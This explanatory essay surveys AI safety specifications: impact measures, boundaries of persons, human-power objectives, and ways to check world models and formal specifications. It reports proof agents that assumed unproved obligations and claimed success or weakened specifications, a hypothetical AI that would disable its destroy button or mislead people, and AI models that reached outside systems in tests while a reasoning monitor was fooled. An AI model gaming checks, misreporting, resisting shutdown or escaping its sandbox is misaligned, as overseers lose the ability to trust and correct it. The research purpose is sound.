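This definition doesn't refer to people or what they want, but it covers a billion things, and a verifier would have to bound the AI's effect on all of them. Armstrong and Levinstein only require the AI to make its best estimate of R, which is enough for a penalty but doesn't give a guarantee.

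Armstrong and Levinstein also need some knowledge of human values to get useful work out of the system. A cure for cancer would change a great many of the facts chosen to measure impact, so the designers have to make an exception for the effects they want. Armstrong and Levinstein say what matters is that the AI has no *important* impact. Another of their penalties is based on whether switching on the AI makes much difference to any of a large set of utility functions, and they suggest choosing the set so that it roughly covers everything people may care about. Choosing that set still requires some knowledge of human values, though much less than picking out the correct utility function.

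### Reachable states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what an agent can no longer bring about. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't, and there is an optional discount for long journeys. The penalty compares the current state s<sub>t</sub> with a baseline state s′<sub>t</sub>:

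d(s<sub>t</sub>; s′<sub>t</sub>) = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>s</sub> max(R(s′<sub>t</sub>; s) − R(s<sub>t</sub>; s), 0)

This penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S. Suppose a room contains some vases, a state records which of them are intact, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. At the start the agent can reach every state. Each vase it breaks halves the number of states it can still reach, so without discounting the penalty after j breakages is 1 − 2<sup>−j</sup>. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds only about 0.001.

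If one of the vases is replaced with a person, whom the states describe only as alive or dead, killing the person also halves the number of reachable states, so it receives the same penalty as breaking a vase. Describing the person in more detail would raise the penalty, but so would describing the vase in more detail. One critic of such measures asked how an agent that had to drive over a person, some pigeons or some cats could make the right choice by counting lost options. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value the reachability of some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, but this would add knowledge of human values to the measure.

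The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues tested several in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares, and scored each agent from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour.

- In a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. An agent that compared the present with the starting state took the dish off the belt, because it treated the eating of the sushi as an irreversible change to prevent. It scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.
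- On another belt, a vase is about to fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. An agent that compared the present with a world in which it had never acted rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. That happened with the discounted penalty, and it also scored 0.
- A third level has a box in the way. Penalising only the loss of the baseline state failed here, because every push was irreversible and incurred the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalised pushing the box into a corner more than pushing it aside, and came close to a perfect score.

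Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment fixed the first two failures. With this baseline, relative reachability did well on all three levels. But the agent needed a perfect model of the environment to predict what would follow from doing nothing, and the exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a gridworld. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a moving car, as it was in defining harm.

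### Attainable goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with attainable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent its real task plus a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. Let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

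R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| / Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the agent is. For example, let there be two auxiliary goals, which the agent could achieve to degrees 10 and 6 if it did nothing. Some action changes these to 7 and 8. The changes add up to 5, the total ability is 16, and with Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 5/16, or about 0.21. An action worth 1 to the task is still worth taking.

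The formula penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If somebody is about to turn the agent off, disabling the switch greatly improves its ability to achieve almost any goal.

The full method achieved the best outcome on all five gridworld levels. It didn't push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable the off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt or interfere with a moving pallet. Relative reachability, using a baseline in which the agent never acts, succeeded on three levels, and an ordinary agent succeeded on two. The world model mattered here too, since the successful agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, and a version without one disabled the off-switch.

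Five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, one would expect to need an enormous number. Turner and colleagues conclude that these abilities are correlated, so an agent that preserves its options for arbitrary goals will often preserve them for the goal its designers intended. This is the best evidence that a measure can protect what people value without specifying what that is.

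### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread chaotically. The paper described avoiding side effects as a large, unsolved problem, and said that both reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

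The following year, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, did so with attainable utility. They went from worlds with dozens of states to worlds with billions, and used only one auxiliary goal, taken from a small network that had learned to compress images of the game. The side-effect score measured how far the agent had disturbed patterns of green cells, which had no effect on its reward. The agent was compared with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

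| Task | Side effects compared with the unpenalised agent | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder agent, penalised for every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility agent on the second and third tasks. But on the fourth, it moved erratically and usually earned no reward, because random growth changed the world regardless of what the agent did.

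These are good results for a method given no instructions about green cells, but they are far from a guarantee. Even the best agent still caused more than a quarter of the damage, and when Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. The scoring also relied on a value judgment, because the rules of the Game of Life don't make green cells better than red ones. The game's designers decided that green cells were worth preserving and red ones were worth removing.

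### Value-free, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that it is hard to design an impact measure that makes no reference to human values, prevents every catastrophic plan, and still lets the AI do useful things. One of his examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A value-free measure has to treat AlphaGo the same way whether or not people have that value. If it permits AlphaGo, it fails to prevent a catastrophe in the society that has that value, and if it forbids AlphaGo, it rules out a harmless and useful project in ours.

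Shah also pointed out that a penalty large enough to stop the AI from doing anything would meet nearly all the criteria that Turner had proposed for a good impact measure. (Turner withdrew his endorsement of that way of grading measures in 2020.)

In their discussion, Turner asked for an example of an existential catastrophe with a low objective impact and said he hadn't seen one yet. He also warned that people had often called problems with impact measures unsolvable shortly before someone solved them. One participant suggested that the AI could release a hidden helper that takes over distant resources and cancels every effect the measure could detect. Turner answered that such a helper would change how well other agents could achieve their goals, so his measure would penalise its release. Another participant described a world in which AI makes everything change faster and faster, until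 people depend on it completely and no longer have any say in their future. It is hard to see why this would have a larger objective impact than the good future in which AI helps people through the same upheaval. This second example seems much stronger because it doesn't depend on the AI evading the measure.

Shah didn't claim to have proved his point, and his argument has a gap. It shows that no value-free measure can work for every set of values people could have had, but designers only need one that works for the values people do have. A measure might do that without referring to values, as the random goals in SafeLife did for green cells. The designers would still have to compare its results with human values to know that it worked.

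A society that treasured human Go players would also differ from ours physically, since its members would have different brains and would react to AlphaGo with despair. A measure that took people's reactions into account could therefore tell the two societies apart without a definition of value. But it would need a world model that predicted what those people cared about, so knowledge of their values would still be required, in the model rather than in the specification.

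Krakovna came to agree with Shah. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host, Daniel Filan, asked her how steering a hurricane into an important city differs from an effect that nobody minds, except in how much people care. She replied that a measure both value-agnostic and useful in the intended way is probably impossible. Defenders of impact measures can still pursue the more modest aim of needing less information about values than a full specification would. Some of that information may already be present in the agent's environment. Turner and colleagues describe a method, which Shah helped to develop, that infers preferences from the state of the world when the agent encounters it. If a room is full of intact vases, people have presumably taken care not to break them.

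### The boundaries of persons

Dalrymple's own proposal doesn't try to be value-free. Writing as davidad, he proposed the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that there is some set of features of the world's future that people can understand, that humanity would very likely survive if all of them were kept near zero, and that AI could feasibly keep them there. The features don't have to capture everything good, only imply that the worst things stay limited and that everyone keeps some minimum, such as access to enough resources for their previous standard of living. He cites law as a precedent, because societies have reduced bad behaviour by writing increasingly formal rules about what is definitely bad.

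His main hope for finding such features was the boundary between a person and the rest of the world. One formal version is a Markov blanket, a set of variables B that separates inside from outside in the sense that

P(inside, outside | B) = P(inside | B) · P(outside | B)

Once one knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside. For a person, the blanket would include the skin and the senses. The specification would then forbid the AI from breaching anyone's boundary the way a bullet, a virus or a dose of radiation does. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* presents this as a minimal morality for the first powerful AI systems, which would not have to value people for their own sake. Dalrymple commented that it gave a good picture of his best hope at the time.

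The proposal is deliberately incomplete. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes Dalrymple as saying that it would protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer happens inside a person's boundary and treating it would mean crossing that boundary. The post also objects that no finite set of rules could ensure humanity's survival, and that an AI following a rule such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could still produce a dystopia.

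Boundaries rule out killing people and drugging the water. They don't obviously rule out imprisonment, since a locked door never touches the prisoner's skin, unless the boundary also includes some space around each person. Deception enters through the eyes and ears, and closing the boundary there would block all communication. Surgery crosses the boundary too, and it differs from a stabbing largely in the patient's consent, which depends on what the patient believes and why. Starving someone doesn't cross the boundary at all, so *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* adds clean water, clean air and "a tractably small set of other desiderata" to the specification.

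That addition brings back the list of clauses, although the list may now be shorter because one general idea has replaced several of them. It may not stay short. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, or unfree if they have a master who could interfere at any time, even if the master never does. An AI that controlled everything and left everyone alone would be such a master. The comparison with law is also limited. Legislatures keep amending the law as people find loopholes, and those people are no cleverer than the legislators, but in Dalrymple's plan the AI's top-level policy might run for some decades.

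### Preserving human power

Impact measures are based on what the AI can still do, whereas *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that tries to increase what people can do. The AI estimates how well each person could attain a wide range of goals they might have, without knowing or guessing what anyone actually wants.

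A second version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives much of the formula from axioms. Let C<sub>g</sub> be the probability that person h attains goal g if they pursue it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

I<sub>h</sub> = log₂ Σ<sub>g</sub> C<sub>g</sub><sup>ζ</sup>

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power. A prisoner with only one attainable goal has none. The AI then combines everyone's power into

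P = −log₂ Σ<sub>h</sub> 2<sup>−ξI<sub>h</sub></sup>

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Further formulas add up P over time and over uncertain futures.

The 2025 experiment used a small grid world with one simulated person, who wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know the person's goal, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, opened the door and then moved out of the way.

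This measure makes imprisoning people bad by definition, but the choice of ξ still depends on values. Suppose ξ = 1, as the 2025 version recommends, and three people each have a choice between two goals, or 1 bit. The sum in the formula is 3 × ½ = 1.5. If the AI takes away one person's choice and gives the other two five options each, the sum becomes 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4. A smaller sum means a larger P, so by this measure the AI should make the change. The 2026 version proves that no gain to k other people with 1 bit each can justify taking someone's last bit if k ≤ 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ has to be about 33. Choosing between 1 and 33 is a moral decision about how many people may benefit at one person's expense.

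Somebody also has to choose the set of possible goals and, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge, decide who counts as human. Their AI has some worrying tendencies too. It would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because losing it permanently would leave people with less power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them less able to attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham say this isn't clearly undesirable, since the AI would do it only when it increased total power. Many people would disagree, and the sequence of specifications has a clause against this behavior.

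The objective also relies on a very rich world model. To calculate a person's power, the AI has to predict how they would behave under every goal they might have, including their mistakes, their habits and what they expect of others. Heitzig and Potham say that training such a model would be difficult, and they set that problem aside. They warn, however, that a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour could lead to "wishful thinking". Their follow-up work is meant to estimate this measure of power in worlds too large for exact calculation.

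### A ranking, a boundary and a sufficient condition

Part of the disagreement is about what "knowledge of human values" means, because it can refer to very different amounts:

- A full ranking puts every possible outcome in order from best to worst.
- A rough boundary says only which outcomes are catastrophes.
- A sufficient condition picks out some outcomes that are certainly not catastrophes and ignores the rest.

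With eight possible outcomes, there are 40,320 ways to rank them but only 256 ways to divide them into catastrophes and non-catastrophes. A sufficient condition for avoiding catastrophe requires knowing only one acceptable outcome. For hearing, a full ranking would cover all of a person's tastes in music, and a boundary would give the exact exposure at which that person's ears suffer damage. The 80-decibel limit is a sufficient condition for avoiding damage, but because it relies on so little knowledge, it also forbids some concerts that would have done no harm.

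If C is the set of catastrophes and Q is the set of outcomes the specification allows, safety requires Q ∩ C = ∅. Q doesn't have to include everything outside C.

| Proposal | Knowledge of values needed | What the world model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Adding clauses until nothing terrible passes | A rough boundary | Deaths at first, then beliefs, institutions and desires |
| Low-impact AI | A sufficient condition, plus a loophole for each wanted effect | Billions of varied facts, with and without the AI |
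| Relative reachability and attainable utility | A sufficient condition, plus an exchange rate between impact and reward | What the agent could still do after each action |
| Boundaries of persons | A sufficient condition, including rules about consent and basic needs | Every way of affecting a person's body, and whether the person agreed |
| Maximising human power | A full ranking by power, which has to agree with human values wherever the AI's search leads | How everyone would behave under any goal they might have |

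Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power has to meet a weaker standard if it is used as a limit rather than maximized. They mention requiring that human power never fall below its starting level, although there may be no available action that meets this requirement. Staying within the limit would only have to be sufficient for avoiding catastrophe. How the measure ranks safe outcomes would no longer matter, and neither would the risk of pushing a stand-in for human values to its extreme, which is familiar from Goodhart's law.

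Dalrymple's side is therefore right that ruling out catastrophe doesn't require a full ranking. A sufficient condition might not mention values at all. But somebody has to know that Q and C don't overlap, which requires a judgment about every outcome in Q. If Q contains very little, that judgment is easy, but the guarantee is close to vacuous. As Q expands to allow more useful work, it takes in more unfamiliar outcomes, and people have to decide whether each kind would be a catastrophe. Shah's three-way conflict becomes a matter of degree. A specification can be safe while using very little knowledge of values, but it will permit less than one that uses more.

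The 80-decibel limit works well because doctors know what damages ears, everyone agrees that deafness is the harm to avoid, and a cheap meter can measure the sound. The limits on chlorine in the town's water have the same advantages. None of the proposals for AI in general has such a limit. The proposals that specify the least about human values restrict change of any kind or protect whatever people might want, and they need a world model at least as rich as the one needed for "no catastrophe" itself.

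## How a world model and a specification can be checked

A gatekeeper that relies on a world model and a safety specification can go wrong because the proof, the model or the specification is faulty. A faulty proof is the least worrying of the three, because proofs are easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that the object found is a needle. A few hundred lines of code can do the checking, and people can read that code themselves.

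No program can do the same for the model or the specification, because it would have to compare them with the world and a person's intention, which are not formal objects. Someone has to inspect the water plant, for example, to learn about its second dosing station.

### Why cheap proofs make the gap matter more

Advocates of GS AI hoped that AI would do the specialised work of verification, and for software it increasingly does. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software, most of which AI agents wrote and verified. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 obligations, most of them about avoiding errors such as overflow. For one encryption scheme, a junior developer had needed about six weeks to produce comparable code and proofs, while the agents needed about six hours of human supervision. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in human effort,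 but this rests on a single comparison. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on building whole verified software projects. GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both the code and the proofs.

Philipp's collection still contained serious mistakes. One program implements SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. SSH derives its encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The proof checker accepted every proof because nobody had written the order into the specification. The mistake was found only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with an independent SSH program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the statement being proved.

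In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Specifications also become harder to check, partly because there are more of them. A person who spends six weeks on a proof gets to know the specification and may notice something odd about it. If agents produce hundreds of proofs in that time, somebody has to review hundreds of specifications without that familiarity.

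The agents can also make the specifications worse. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some obligations, it told the proof tool to assume them and reported success. A new rule stopped this, but the agent then excluded code from verification in many places. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) also found that agents tend to weaken what has to be proved, or add unsound assumptions, if that gets the proof accepted. It recommends that human experts take responsibility for the formal statements and leave the detailed proof work to the agents.

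### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides some of the best evidence on where mistakes survive a proof. The study examined three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers, each with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail.

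| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program was correct |
| Specifications | 2 | A test for a violation could never fail |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None in more than eight months of searching |

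Most of the 11 bugs in the first row are errors in a very small world model. The proofs assumed, for example, that the network delivers messages reliably or that a disk write finishes even if the server crashes, and neither is always true.

The other specification bug was a missing requirement that the server carry out each request only once, even if the network delivers it twice. The server had code to ensure this, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the proof still passed. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their idea of correctness didn't include this property. The researchers counted it as a bug because most people who use such a system would expect the property, so the two sides disagreed about what the system was intended to do.

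This study supports arguments on both sides of the GS AI debate. Verification seems to have worked very well where it applied, since unverified systems of this kind have many bugs in their protocols. The mistakes were concentrated in a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified code, and a testing kit aimed at those edges detected 13 of the 16. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the result is encouraging for any system whose assumptions are that compact. The assumptions behind "no catastrophe" are not that compact, and they can't be tested by duplicating a few messages.

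### Expert audit and the levels of world model

How much an expert can check depends on what the world model is made of. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels. The last column, added here, lists what people still have to check at each level.

| Level | World model | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and design | Only the finished system |
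| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned distribution over causal models | Its predictions, and whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have published |
| 3 | Causal models that experts audit in full | Every variable and causal link |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies physical law | The physical theory, and the description of what is where |
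| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

The top two levels are hard to use for outcomes, although they seem to remove most of the need for judgment. At Level 5, the engineers could prove an output-level limit such as "dose at most 400 mg/s", at least if the controller works as designed. They could not prove that a positive dose, however small, keeps the water below 4 mg/L, because in some possible world a pipe has burst. At Level 4, the laws of physics rule out many possible worlds, but they allow a second dosing station, so somebody still has to find out whether one exists. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels, with Level 5 for sensors and something less rigorous for society.

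A model that includes society therefore needs experts who can read it and notice what is wrong or missing. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a case from software in which expert reviewers missed an omission. GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repetitions, and the reviewers labelled it "strong". An automated check then found that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list. Across the whole set of specifications, automated checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human reviewers had missed.

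The reviewers could have agreed with every line of that specification and still missed the mistake, because the mistake was an omission. In a world model, the missing line could be about anything. Experts can't yet leave this work to AI. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of real computer systems often omit important behaviours while allowing states that the system never reaches. Making a model sound usually means allowing some extra states, but these models allow extra states and are still unsound because they omit real behaviours.

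### How well AI-written specifications match the intention

Several recent experiments measure how often AI-written specifications match what people intended. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 581 programming-contest problems and asked for formal specifications of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. It converted each specification into runnable code and checked it against the contests' official tests and inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other frontier models managed 51% to 58%, and often failed on problems they could write a correct program for.

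Some specifications that passed every test may still be wrong, since adding more tests, and more varied ones, steadily lowered the scores. An AI judge that read the specifications instead of running them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problem reports from software projects. The model resolved 85% of them on its own and 95% when it received a correct formal specification. Writing its own specification didn't help, and only 56% of the ones it wrote passed an audit. Most of the specifications that failed constrained only part of the required behaviour. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every test were still wrong. This is good evidence that formal specifications are worth having, and that the main difficulty is now getting a correct one.

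Newer models will presumably score higher without necessarily closing the gap. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that more capable models wrote more specifications that the tools accepted, but how well these matched the requirements didn't improve in proportion. An agent learns of a syntax error immediately but gets no such signal when a specification fails to match its requirements. Philipp's main lesson is that agents achieve only what they get feedback on.

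One way to provide that feedback is to translate the specification back into English. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *claimcheck* that a judge who has just read the request "sort a list" will expect the specification to describe sorting. So they have one AI model explain the specification without seeing the request, and another compare the explanation with the request. They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages, and scored each method by averaging the share of correct statements it accepted and the share of defective ones it caught. A judge that saw the request and the statement together scored 80% to 84%, while the blind translation scored 88% to 93%.

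That is a real improvement for such a simple method, but it still missed about one in nine defective statements in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. The researchers had deliberately introduced those defects through simple edits. In the part of the test that used programs, all 182 defective specifications had passed formal verification.

These tasks are also much easier than specifying safety, because each has a short requirement and people largely agree on the right answer. Even so, Ma and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

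### Searching for counterexamples

People are often better at judging a case than at reading a formula, so GS AI researchers want AI systems to look for revealing cases. Such a case might show that two proposed specifications conflict, or that a plan can satisfy a specification in an unintended way. For the water plant, it could be a day when every household receives 3.9 mg/L but a dialysis clinic, which isn't a household, receives 6 mg/L. An engineer who saw this case would immediately correct the specification.

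Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user what the output should be. If the user wants the elements that two lists share, the tool might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" means that repeated elements should appear only once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

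The study is small, but the gain is large for a few yes-or-no questions. It depends on users recognising the right answer, which is easy for two short lists. When harm depends on hidden facts, as with the diamond in the vault, a person may approve the wrong case. The search also has to reach the important cases. Lahiri reports that AI-written conditions on programs' outputs caught only one in eight real bugs in a well-known collection, though these included some that an older tool had missed.

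Counterexamples can test a world model too. The programs in SWE-Proof call many existing functions, and verifying all of them would take too long. Ma and colleagues therefore replace each function with an assumption about what it does, which may be looser than its actual behavior. They run the real function on random and specially chosen inputs, and reject the assumption if any result violates it. They also reject it if it is too weak to complete the proof. A conservative world model needs the same balance between soundness and usefulness. Researchers can find that balance by trial and error here because they can run the functions as often as they like, but they can't try thousands of plans on an economy to see which assumptions fail.

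Another method is to give the checker something it should reject. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program and checks whether the proof still passes, which would suggest that the specification is too weak. The builders of a gatekeeper could likewise submit plans that they know to be harmful. If the gatekeeper approves one, they have found a flaw in the gatekeeper, but if it blocks them all, they have evidence only about the kinds of harm they thought to test.

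### What a record of correct predictions can establish

People could also check a world model by comparing its predictions with what happens. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that correct predictions give little reason to trust a model unless a simple theory explains them. His example is a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests doesn't show that the program will get the next multiplication right, because each entry in the table could be wrong independently of the others. People trust a pocket calculator because they understand a general method that works for any two numbers, and the tests confirm that the calculator follows it.

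The same applies to the water plant. A few measurements are enough to confirm that the concentration is D/Q, because the formula follows from the fact that chlorine doesn't appear from nowhere. The engineers can then rely on the formula at untested doses, as long as they know every place where chlorine enters.

Worden's conclusion is too strong for ordinary use. If testers choose cases at random from the ones that will come up in practice, a long run of successes does limit the failure rate, whatever is inside the machine. After n successes and no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

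3/n

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. Being 95% confident of that would take about three million safe miles. They add that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same, and that we should assume the use of powerful AI will change them by creating new situations.

Even if conditions never changed, the record of correct predictions would have to be very long. With one step per hour, a 99.9% guarantee for a year requires a model that errs less than once in 8.8 million steps. Demonstrating this from predictions alone, with 95% confidence, takes about 26 million correct predictions in a row, or 3,000 years of hourly predictions. Three thousand similar water plants could collect that record in a year if their errors were independent, but a model of the world economy can't be tested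 in parallel this way because there is only one world economy.

A simple theory would shorten the wait, and Worden wants world models to consist of symbolic programs that people can reason about. But he also argues that the models must cover the social world, since many of AI's harmful consequences depend on how people act. These demands are hard to meet together because simple theories that make accurate predictions are common in physics but rare in the study of human behavior.

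### Monitoring and falling back

Even if nobody can establish in advance that a world model is right, a runtime monitor like the one Ammann proposes can check for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a backup. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version for a self-driving car in which the backup has a more limited specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

Using several layers of protection lets one catch what another misses. This principle, called defence in depth, is the usual reply to Hatfield-Dodds's remark that a true guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Ammann's thesis gives it as the purpose of runtime monitoring. Philipp's experience supports it, since known test answers, independent programs and human review all caught faults that the proofs had missed.

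If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerously wrong and its monitor has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of both is one in 10,000. But a monitor adds little if it misses the same things as the model. At the water plant, the readings from a meter on the main pipe will match the model's predictions even while the forgotten dosing station downstream adds chlorine. The engineers need a sensor beyond that station, but they would install one only if they suspected a problem there.

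So Hatfield-Dodds is at least right that if safety depends on the monitor, the number on the certificate is not the probability of harm. To get that probability, someone has to add the chance that the model is wrong and the monitor fails to notice, which a proof does not provide.

In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that show how several layers can share one false assumption. During security tests, its AI models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems. The tests were supposed to run offline, and the models' instructions said so, but a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. One incident happened in January, and the company missed it in its first search of about 141,000 records. The company hadn't anticipated such behaviour in its testing before release either.

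Anthropic then tried its newer monitors on the records. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because it accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. None of these tests came with a formal proof, so the incidents aren't evidence against proofs themselves. But a gatekeeper that assumed the computer was isolated would have been wrong about whether it was connected to the internet, which is about as simple as a fact about the world can be.

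### When the warning comes too late

A monitor and its fallback prevent harm only if

t<sub>detect</sub> + t<sub>respond</sub> < t<sub>harm</sub>

where all three times start when the model first goes wrong. If a sensor at the water plant detects too much chlorine after two minutes, and a valve can divert the water within another minute, a household ten minutes downstream is safe. If the only sensor is in the household's kitchen, somebody may already have had a drink. Engineers can often move the sensor. With a virus, the first unexpected observation may be a sick patient, who has already infected others, and there may be no valve to close.

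Rare events cause a different problem, because the first strong evidence against a dangerously wrong model may be the catastrophe. Suppose the model puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a million per day, and the true risk is one in a thousand. The chance of a catastrophe within a year is then about 31%. In the other 69% of cases, the year passes without one, as the model predicted, which multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong model over the correct one by about 1.4.

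A world model's predictions about a catastrophe are easier to check if the catastrophe has warning signs. For example, pipes often leak before they burst, so a monitor can count leaks. But knowing which signs to look for requires a model of how the catastrophe happens. A search for plans that pass verification can also lead to unfamiliar plans whose warning signs nobody has recorded.

### What would count as passing

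For software, researchers have workable ways to decide when to stop checking. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes a formal model of part of a graphics programming language, which a team from Imperial College London built with experts at Google. The team compared the model with the official text, several collections of tests, an existing checking tool and the experts' own judgment. Every disagreement exposed a mistake in at least one of these, which the team corrected. They then searched programs well above the size at which the last problem had appeared and found no more. Some larger program could still reveal a problem, but stopping there is sensible because most such mistakes show up in small examples.

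A catastrophe that has never happened provides no examples to check a world model against. Builders of nuclear reactors have a similar problem, so they test the parts and work out how those parts could fail together. If two safety systems each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. But if a flood disables both systems once in every 10,000 times they are needed, they will fail together about 100 times as often as that calculation predicts. Even excellent tests of the individual systems can miss this risk.

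Ammann's proposed screen for viruses could also be tested in parts. Researchers could measure in a laboratory whether particular proteins bind, without releasing anything. If they checked 3,000 of the model's predictions that a pair of proteins is harmless and all were right, they could be 95% confident that the model is wrong about fewer than one such pair in 1,000. But a new virus might require 30,000 such predictions, so the model could still make about 30 mistakes, any of which might let the virus through. The new virus may also have proteins unlike any in the test, especially if somebody designed it to pass the screen.

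A standard statistical rule lets us estimate how complete a list of causes is. The chance that the next failure has a cause nobody has seen before is roughly the share of past failures whose cause occurred only once. If water plants have recorded 1,000 failures, and 20 of them had causes that occurred only once, the next failure has about a 2% chance of having a new cause. This works for water plants because they fail often and people keep records, but it can't be applied to global catastrophes from AI because there are no past cases.

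It is much easier to say what would count as failing a check than passing one. If a model is supposed to be a sound overapproximation, a single observation outside its limits proves it wrong. Its builders could publish those limits in advance and pay outsiders to look for violations, much as ARIA pays a team to attack its verified software. If capable people searched for years, under conditions as different as possible from the builders' own tests, and found no violations, there would be good reason to trust the model to assess the kinds of plans they had tried. There would be less reason to trust it to assess plans from an AI system more inventive than they were.
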